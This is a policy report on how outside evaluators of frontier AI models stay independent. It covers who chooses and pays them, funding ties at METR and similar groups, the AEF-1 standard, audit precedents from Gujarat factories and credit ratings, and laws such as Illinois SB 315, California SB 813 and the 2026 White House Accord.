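Evaluators may also come to think like the staff. They eat lunch with the people whose work they are judging, hear the reasons for shortcuts, and may hope for a job there. Nobody has measured this effect in AI, where outside evaluators have worked inside developers for only months. As a precaution, certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have examined. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods. The public should care more about bans on joining the developer, which protect the evaluator's judgement, than about bans on joining a competitor, which protect the developer's secrets.

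Short visits limit these friendships, but six weeks is little time to learn how a company of OpenAI's size works. Rotating a few members of a permanent team would probably be a better compromise. Colleagues outside the company could also review the team's conclusions, if the developer let them see the evidence.

### When contact with outsiders is in dispute

Embedded evaluators need employees who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how risky talking can be for those employees. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting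 its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the way it was done. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, since someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator could still share something that a policy forbids, and a company could punish that breach more harshly than it deserves.

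OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, announced five weeks later, sets clearer rules. An employee who answers Apollo's questions can point to the list of approved employees, which should make a similar dispute less likely. But an employee who has a safety concern and isn't on the list knows that Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can discuss it properly. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, Apollo may have trouble hearing from the employees it would learn most from.

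## Can an evaluator stay independent if the developer chooses and pays it?

Anthropic chose Accenture to evaluate its models, pays it directly and can stop paying it. Economists call this arrangement issuer-pays, after the bond market, where the company that issues a bond pays an agency to rate it. Companies also pay their own financial auditors. The arrangement is common partly because nobody else has much reason to pay. A public report helps thousands of readers, but each would rather someone else paid for it.

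### How a client gets a lenient report

A developer can weaken an evaluator's independence without offering a bribe. It chooses a qualified evaluator it expects to get on with. If the evaluator then finds something bad, it can say so bluntly, or it can call the problem minor, accept the developer's explanation or leave the matter for a later assessment. The developer pays either way, but it can hire someone else for the next model, and the evaluator knows this while writing the report. Strict evaluators lose work to lenient ones, so the market can become more lenient even if no evaluator changes its standards.

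Shopping around for an evaluator can inflate results even when every evaluator is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed this for bonds in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. If an issuer can collect several honest ratings and publish only the best, published ratings will be too high on average. The problem is worse for complicated assets, because honest raters disagree more about them. Suppose three evaluators each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. A developer that keeps asking until one passes its unsafe model has a 27 per cent chance of success. Readers who see only the favourable report can't tell that there were others.

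An evaluator's need to protect its reputation discourages leniency, since a developer gets little from a report that nobody believes. The strength of this incentive depends partly on how many clients the evaluator has. Suppose it has five, each worth the same future profit. An honest but harsh report loses one client. A lenient report loses none unless someone exposes it, and then all five leave. Honesty is therefore more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above one in five. The threshold is one in 20 for an evaluator with 20 clients and one in two for an evaluator with two.

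Only a few companies build frontier models, so staying independent is much harder for an evaluator that specialises in them than for a firm that tests chatbots for hundreds of shops. Lax evaluators are also least likely to be caught when the dangers they test for are rare.

The example is too pessimistic in assuming that a harsh report always loses the client. Anthropic gave METR more access after METR published several critical reviews. A developer has a reason to keep a strict evaluator if it wants people to believe the evaluator's findings, at least while the criticism is bearable.

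### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on what happens when these incentives change comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants that were likely to pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Of 473 plants, they picked 233 at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one for two years. The new system made four changes at once:

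- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were recording false numbers to make plants appear compliant.

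Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them. That makes it hard to blame the false reports under the old system on a few dishonest firms.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If readings follow a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to cleaner than about 58 per cent of plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

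Because the researchers made the changes together, we can't tell how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central pool might see a much smaller effect.

Paying evaluators from a pool is the easiest part to copy for AI, since it only takes a contract with someone other than the developer. Random assignment is harder. Any competent auditor could measure emissions from any chimney, but few evaluators can test a frontier model for biological risks, and each needs time to learn the developer's systems. A regulator could still choose at random among the two or three that qualify.

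Repeat checks may be easier for AI than for factory pollution. A factory's emissions will have changed by the time a second team arrives, but a developer can save the exact version of a model and let another evaluator run the same test on it. This works less well for a judgement, such as METR's that the risk of catastrophe is low, than for a score, because there is no single measurement to repeat. Paying evaluators for accuracy has the same limitation, although researchers could plant known faults in a model and reward the evaluators who find them.

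Gujarat also had numerical pollution limits and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding them, so more truthful audits put the dirtiest plants at greater risk of penalties. An accurate report on an AI model will have less effect if nobody has decided what result is unacceptable.

### What went wrong with credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies that graded their securities. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency would go to another. The agencies gave that grade, AAA, to many securities built from risky mortgages. When house prices fell, many of these securities lost most of their value.

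There is good evidence that agencies give bonds higher ratings when the issuer pays. Moody's began charging issuers for rating corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's also began charging them, it raised its ratings and the gap closed.

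But issuer-pays had been in place for over 30 years by 2008, and ratings of ordinary corporate bonds had not failed on anything like this scale. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) puts much of the blame on the securities themselves. Banks pooled thousands of loans, divided the pool into layers and sometimes repackaged the layers again. Each step magnified small mistakes in estimating how many borrowers would default, and how likely they were to default together. An agency with no conflict of interest could therefore have been badly wrong too. Some investors also liked generous ratings, because financial rules let them hold less capital against highly rated securities, so making investors pay might not have made the agencies much stricter.

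The two explanations are compatible. A bank could more easily shop for a good rating when nobody was sure what the right one was, and the agencies had less reason to question a model that produced favorable ratings. AI evaluation also has immature methods and a small number of large clients. Changing who pays would remove one source of error but would not improve the weak methods.

### Selling advice to the company you judge

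An evaluator's independence may depend less on its evaluation fee than on what else it sells to the developer. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. An auditor in that position can lose about twice as much by upsetting the client as it would if it sold only the audit.

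Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors of public companies from selling those clients certain other services, including bookkeeping, financial system design and legal work. They may still sell others, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves in advance. The act also put this committee, which consists of independent board members, in charge of hiring and overseeing the auditor. Before, this was often done by managers, whose work the auditor checks. The company still pays for its own audit.

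The evidence that selling other services to audit clients corrupts audits is weaker than the Enron scandal suggests. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that, among struggling companies, auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. Fear of lawsuits and lost reputation may have kept them honest. AI evaluators have less to fear from lawsuits so far, so a ban on selling other services probably matters more for them.

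*Key Institutional Considerations* argues that licensed AI evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. This rule would remove a reason for evaluators to be too harsh, since a firm that sells repairs gains from finding faults. It would affect deployers at least as much as developers. For example, a consulting firm that helped a bank install its loan assistant could not also do the assurance work. Consulting firms are among the main sellers of both advice and assurance.

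Evaluators who charge can reduce the risk to their independence in other ways. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, declines payment for other assessments and discloses which ones were paid for. It keeps some test questions entirely private so that it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on the others. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes a paid assessment in which staff fix the clinical scenarios and scoring criteria before they see any of the system's answers. The applicant can correct facts but has no control over the ratings. A paying client then can't press the assessors to move the pass mark after a disappointing result, though it can still choose not to hire them again.

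### Evaluators that take no fee

METR avoids developer fees by relying mainly on donations, and it says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

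In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is about $2 million for each of its roughly 35 employees, so no developer could put METR out of business by withholding a fee. Some evaluators are less secure. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to fund the assessments needed.

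METR does accept free use of developers' models, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that METR's are probably worth millions of dollars. Adan and colleagues, in their study of African evaluation projects, treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but a developer's credits as only partly so, because the developer can take them back. METR could presumably use its donations to buy tokens for public models, but it would still need a developer's agreement to get access to an unreleased one.

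Donors can have interests of their own. Gyges says the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation that funds much nonprofit work on AI, are investors in Anthropic. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the research centre from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. According to Gyges, METR has largely cut its direct financial tie to Coefficient Giving, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits this can't be proved. If the $71 million includes this grant, the grant makes up about a seventh of it.

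Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in with METR, is more exposed. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Much larger sums, up to $40 billion a year, depend on two AI companies selling shares to the public. An evaluator whose donor is waiting for such a sale has a reason to want it to go well, and a damning report just beforehand could hurt it.

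Evaluators also share donors. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the main supporters of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Schmidt Sciences also supports METR directly, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports it through its recommendations. Donors can have influence without interfering with any report, because they help decide which evaluators exist. Many of these donors give because they worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, which might lead the evaluators they choose to see too much danger. The donors' investments would push evaluators to see too little. We can't tell which effect is larger, but a group of evaluators with the same few donors is less varied than the number of organisations suggests.

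Personal ties are harder to trace than money. METR disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts developers' staff. Gyges credits METR for its candour, but argues that an accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to withdraw from an audit. That rule depends on having plenty of other accountants, but relatively few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and many of them trained, worked or lived near one another. It seems feasible to keep staff off assessments of companies where they have close friends or partners, but excluding everyone with a friend at any developer might leave nobody to do the work.

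Even an evaluator with secure funding and no personal ties to the developer needs the developer to invite it back. Adan and colleagues cite the researcher Meredith Whittaker's term for the result, "structural capture". People who depend on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that could end their access, even if no one censors them. Gyges makes this point about METR, since Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time. METR's critical reviews are evidence that the pressure has not silenced it, but they can't show whether the pressure softened any of its conclusions.

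### A standard written by evaluators

Evaluators have tried to set rules for themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published its AEF-1 standard in December 2025. The standard covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis and openness about methods. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator must at least be able to send the model any query it likes, and should preferably have access to the model's inner workings. It also needs enough computing power and time to explore, and should decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. A checklist helps evaluators report whether they met these conditions.

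Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questions whether the Forum's twelve members are independent. In this account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how we would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity funded by the same investors paid for the environmental checks. The test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks many would.

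People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and Bak-Coleman then wrote a second essay about the standard, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). It opens with an invented example. A founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job, and he writes a favourable report. The essay argues that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

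The standard does include a general condition that "the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation," and an honest evaluator would have to report all of these relationships to meet it. Bak-Coleman's criticism therefore applies mainly to the specific questions, but people filling in a checklist tend to disclose only what those questions cover.

The question about employment, for example, covers only staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it or is waiting for a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

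Bak-Coleman found that one person who worked on METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR's checklist answer was still no. Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own report for this, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks even though the question didn't require it. Bak-Coleman also found that Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI for METR, then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had named OpenAI as Cunningham's most recent employer. According to Bak-Coleman, the checklist for the later report didn't mention this, and a reader of that report shouldn't have to look for it elsewhere.

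The condition on control also has a gap, because it doesn't bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. It requires only that the "system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which works inside OpenAI and has taken investment from Anthropic. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds, and it is unclear from the public announcements whether the investment gives Anthropic any control. For comparison, Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations, under which an expert with ties to a competing drug's maker may discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

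The Forum could easily fix these gaps by asking about the past four years, current job talks and control by competitors. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't address the incentive to protect future access and lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Disclosure would help with the donors but do little about future access, because every evaluator that depends on invitations would have to disclose the same thing.

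### Who chooses, who pays and who can dismiss

The proposed remedies take different powers away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single independent body to accredit evaluators and fund their work. *Key Institutional Considerations* develops a similar idea in more detail. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose an evaluator for each job. A company could object to the choice because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it found, and an oversight body would recheck a sample of the evaluations, some of them chosen at random. This is close to the Gujarat system, but most of the institutions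 needed to run it don't exist yet.

The paper's main precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects auditors. Companies must pay a fee to support it, but that fee funds the inspections, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Gujarat is the better precedent for paying the evaluators themselves from a pool.

A voluntary pool would be quicker to set up. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, frontier developers would contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. No developer would pay its own evaluator directly. But the Forum is the developers' industry body, so developers as a group could still favour lenient evaluators. Because contributions would be voluntary, any developer could also stop contributing after a bad report.

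Regulators can also order a review when they have a particular worry. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank or other financial firm to be reviewed by an independent "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm always pays. A firm can't avoid the review by dismissing the reviewer. This method suits problems that someone has already noticed, so a regulator would need other ways to find the rest.

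Under a user-fee system, companies help pay for public officials to evaluate their products. American drug companies have paid such fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992. They can't choose a different reviewer, but they can push for a faster review because the fees came with deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though the agency's staff disputed the data. A government AI institute that depended on developers' fees could face similar pressure to finish before a launch.

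A trust puts the money out of the company's reach in advance. Meta created one for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The trust started with $130 million for six years, a little under $22 million a year, and can't return the money. It also holds the members' contracts, and no one can end a contract early without the trustees' agreement. The Board still depends on Meta to refill the trust, so the protection weakens as the money runs down.

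| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer-pays | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Donations, as at METR | Developer, by invitation | Donors | Developer, by withdrawing access; donors, by withdrawing money |
| Voluntary pool | Whoever runs the pool | Developers that join | The pool; developers, by leaving it |
| Compulsory levy with assignment | Fund administrator | All covered developers | Fund administrator or oversight body |
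| Review ordered by a regulator | Regulator or company | Company | Regulator, for the requirement itself |
| User fees | Government agency, using its own staff | Companies | Legislature, by changing the law or the fees |
| Trust | Depends on the trust's rules | Developer, in advance | Trustees; developer, by not refilling the trust |

METR shows that an evaluator can still depend on developers even when they don't pay it. Donors fund METR, but it can work only where a developer grants it access. A voluntary pool or a trust would have the same weakness unless the developer also gave up its right to refuse access. If the law creating a compulsory levy didn't also give evaluators a right to see the models, the levy would spend a lot of money on evaluators whom developers could still refuse.

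## When do laws and government agreements require outside evaluation?

If a law requires a third party to check a developer, the developer can't refuse outside evaluators or use its in-house team instead, even if that team is excellent. So far, Illinois is the only American state with such a law for frontier developers, and its audits begin in 2028.

A legal duty creates demand for outside evaluators but doesn't guarantee that their work will be useful. A developer that only needs a report by a certain date may hire the cheapest firm that qualifies. The public benefit depends on the terms of the duty: which companies must be evaluated, who may evaluate them, how often, what the evaluators examine, and what happens to a developer that fails or refuses.

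### What the Illinois audit covers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. It requires annual audits for companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Only a handful of companies are likely to qualify. A start-up with an equally powerful model but little revenue wouldn't need an auditor. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

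Each large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. (The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.) The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with its framework, but doesn't have to test the model. If a framework promises a test for biological risks before every release, the auditor would check that the in-house team ran the test and that managers reviewed the result. A developer could still pass even if its test was far too easy.

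An audit like this can't replace the in-house team, because it checks that team's work. It also creates more work for people who are good at examining records than for those who are good at attacking models. The act does little to require outside testing. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess risks, and the report published with each new model must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. Using none wouldn't in itself break the law, but the developer would have to disclose it, which could be embarrassing.

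The act makes early outside testing a little easier because giving someone a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A developer can therefore give an outside evaluator access without first publishing a report on the model.

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring a few specialists or subcontracting the technical work to a smaller firm. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor while holding a stake in Goodfire, though OpenAI could. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether the money Accenture makes from helping clients use Claude would count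 as one in Anthropic.

Auditors get access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This is better than relying on the developer's summary, though the developer can make auditors read the material on site and forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy it has redacted itself, and must explain the redactions. A bill published by the New York State Senate would instead have the verifier publish the summary, which would make it harder for a developer to present a critical report as a favourable one.

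A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue, so the fine alone may not persuade it to pay for a thorough audit. Most developers would probably comply anyway, because they wouldn't want customers to see them breaking a safety law. An audit that finds problems doesn't stop a developer from releasing its models, though the attorney general can seek penalties if the developer broke its own framework.

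Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from making companies document their safety processes to making them show that the processes work. That is fair if "work" means that staff follow the processes. The law largely leaves it to the developer to determine whether those processes would catch a dangerous model.

### Will there be anyone to do it?

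The Illinois act, which Anthropic and OpenAI both backed, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there are no agreed standards yet for auditing the safety of frontier models. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the state has described a profession that does not exist.

Firms have a year and a half between the signing and the first audits to prepare. But a firm that hires auditors in 2027 risks the audit requirement being gone by 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal standard also requires independent audits that are at least as strict. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier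 AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York accept federal standards without this condition, and that neither state requires audits. Congress could also override the Illinois law outright, including its condition on federal standards.

### Licences without customers

Under California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside evaluators that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. No developer or deployer has to hire an IVO, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary. Under the same text, the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and the criteria.

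A company might still hire an IVO to protect itself in court. If someone sues over harm done by an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't settle the case. A bank could use the audit as evidence that it took care, and the person suing could argue that the audit missed an obvious problem. Some protection of this kind is probably worth paying for, but its value is hard to estimate before any court has considered such an audit.

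Designation could also make evaluators more honest. IVOs may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, so they still have a reason to please their clients. But the agency can suspend or end a designation because of conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports or security lapses. An evaluator that gives one client a lenient report would risk losing every client that wants a designated evaluator. This incentive will be stronger if the agency rechecks some of the work, which the law doesn't require.

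A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it and SB 813 as Chapters 178 and 179 of the year's statutes. Auditors must register by 2029, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

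The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, estimated that registering auditors would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover all of this, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large consulting firm could easily afford that, but it might put a three-person firm out of business. Each auditor would pay less if taxpayers covered some of the cost or more auditors registered. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which lobbies for software companies, opposed the bill.

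According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, creates a pilot in which the state approves up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against standards it sets. Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass get some support for their case if they are sued. Because the pilot covers AI systems in general, it may be more useful to deployers than a law about frontier models. The limit of five makes the evaluators easier to supervise but leaves each with little competition.

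Two other states have done less. Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April 2026, commissions a study of whether IVOs would be useful. Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would let the attorney general license IVOs and revoke a licence if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

### Europe's exceptions

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to testing by their own staff. This outside testing is more like METR's or SecureBio's work than the Illinois audit is, because the evaluators examine the model.

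Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through a full assessment. Developers therefore don't have to pay outsiders to repeat their work after every small update, but they make the comparison themselves, so the exception relies heavily on their in-house teams.

A signatory can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable for a single launch, since a developer can't hire experts when none are available. But it weakens demand when evaluators are scarce, which is when scarcity would otherwise raise fees and attract new firms. Illinois has no such exception, so a developer that couldn't find a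 competent auditor would break the law.

The AI Act may also help deployers get useful checks. *Key Institutional Considerations* notes that the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on those models. A hospital's evaluator, for example, needs some of this information to work out whether a fault comes from the model or from how the hospital set it up.

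| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Who checks, and how often | What they check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Competent third party, every year | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | Up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | Evaluators that want IVO status | Designated IVOs, whenever a company hires one | Risks of AI systems and models | None for companies that don't use an IVO; an audit is relevant in court |
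| California AB 1405 | Law; registration by 2029 | AI auditors | The registry creates no duty to hire an auditor | Auditors' independence, transparency and integrity | Depends on the registry's rules |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot | Companies that volunteer | Up to five approved IVOs | AI systems, against state standards | Companies that pass get some support in civil cases |
| EU Code of Practice | Published; signing is optional | Signatories with the most capable models | Qualified independent evaluators, for each model unless an exception applies | The model's risks | The AI Act's own duties remain enforceable |

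None of these rules would create many assessments of frontier developers. If six companies met the Illinois thresholds, there would be six audits a year. Each could be large and well paid, but six customers can support only a few specialist firms. Far more organisations deploy AI than develop frontier models. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites a survey in which 91 per cent of North American respondents said that their organisations used AI in at least one business function. A law that required a yearly check of every AI system used to screen job applicants would probably create far more work, and for quite different evaluators.

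### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it is supposed to be "morally binding" and leaves room for legislation later.

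The Accord had no deadlines at first. After meeting the companies on 3 December, the White House published some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

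In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This wording gives the team and the auditor the same task. Monitoring is continuous work, much like what embedded evaluators do, whereas an auditor normally checks someone else's monitoring. A company could therefore interpret the auditor's job in whichever of these two ways was cheaper.

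The deadlines also come in an awkward order, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards. The auditor may therefore have nothing definite to check at first. The company may well ask the auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be judging its own work. The audit itself has no deadline, so a developer could sign a contract on New Year's Eve, receive no report for a year and still meet the hiring deadline.

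The December deadline may create little new work at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with the best-known evaluators. OpenAI already counts its four embedded assessments towards the Accord, and Anthropic has Accenture and METR. Any of the other four developers that still needs an auditor has less than a month to find one. Large professional-services firms can probably take on this work faster than small specialists, even if they know less about frontier models.

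Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to deal with conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Customers might also take a favourable report on a narrow question as approval of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would benefit if companies had to use accredited assessors. The criticism is still right, and the Illinois law shows that legislators can at least write basic rules on competence, payment and access.

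Desai also argues that the work takes both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. If customers and governments come to agree, a typical audit might pair an accounting or security firm with a testing specialist, which the competence rule in Illinois would allow.

### What Congress might require

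Two federal proposals would go further than Illinois, but neither has become law. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. It would have IVOs, licensed by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), audit frontier models for catastrophic risks twice a year. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would also require an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce, but only for very large frontier developers.

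Licensing assurance firms lets a regulator keep out those that know nothing about AI and punish lenient ones without waiting for a disaster. But if only three firms get a licence, they can charge a lot, and the government will struggle to take a licence away when nobody else can do the work.

The Great American AI Act draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*. This would help small evaluators, since one claim over a catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. But fear of lawsuits may help keep financial auditors honest, and careless evaluators would have little to fear from the courts, so the licensing body would have to check their work closely.

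Anthropic has put forward two different plans. One is Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed in June 2026 that a qualified third party should test powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government would be able to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft.

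A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which became public in October, was weaker. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators wouldn't need a licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Both plans would guarantee work for outside evaluators, but under the October draft a developer could more easily choose a lenient one, and an evaluator's warning would be less likely to stop a release.

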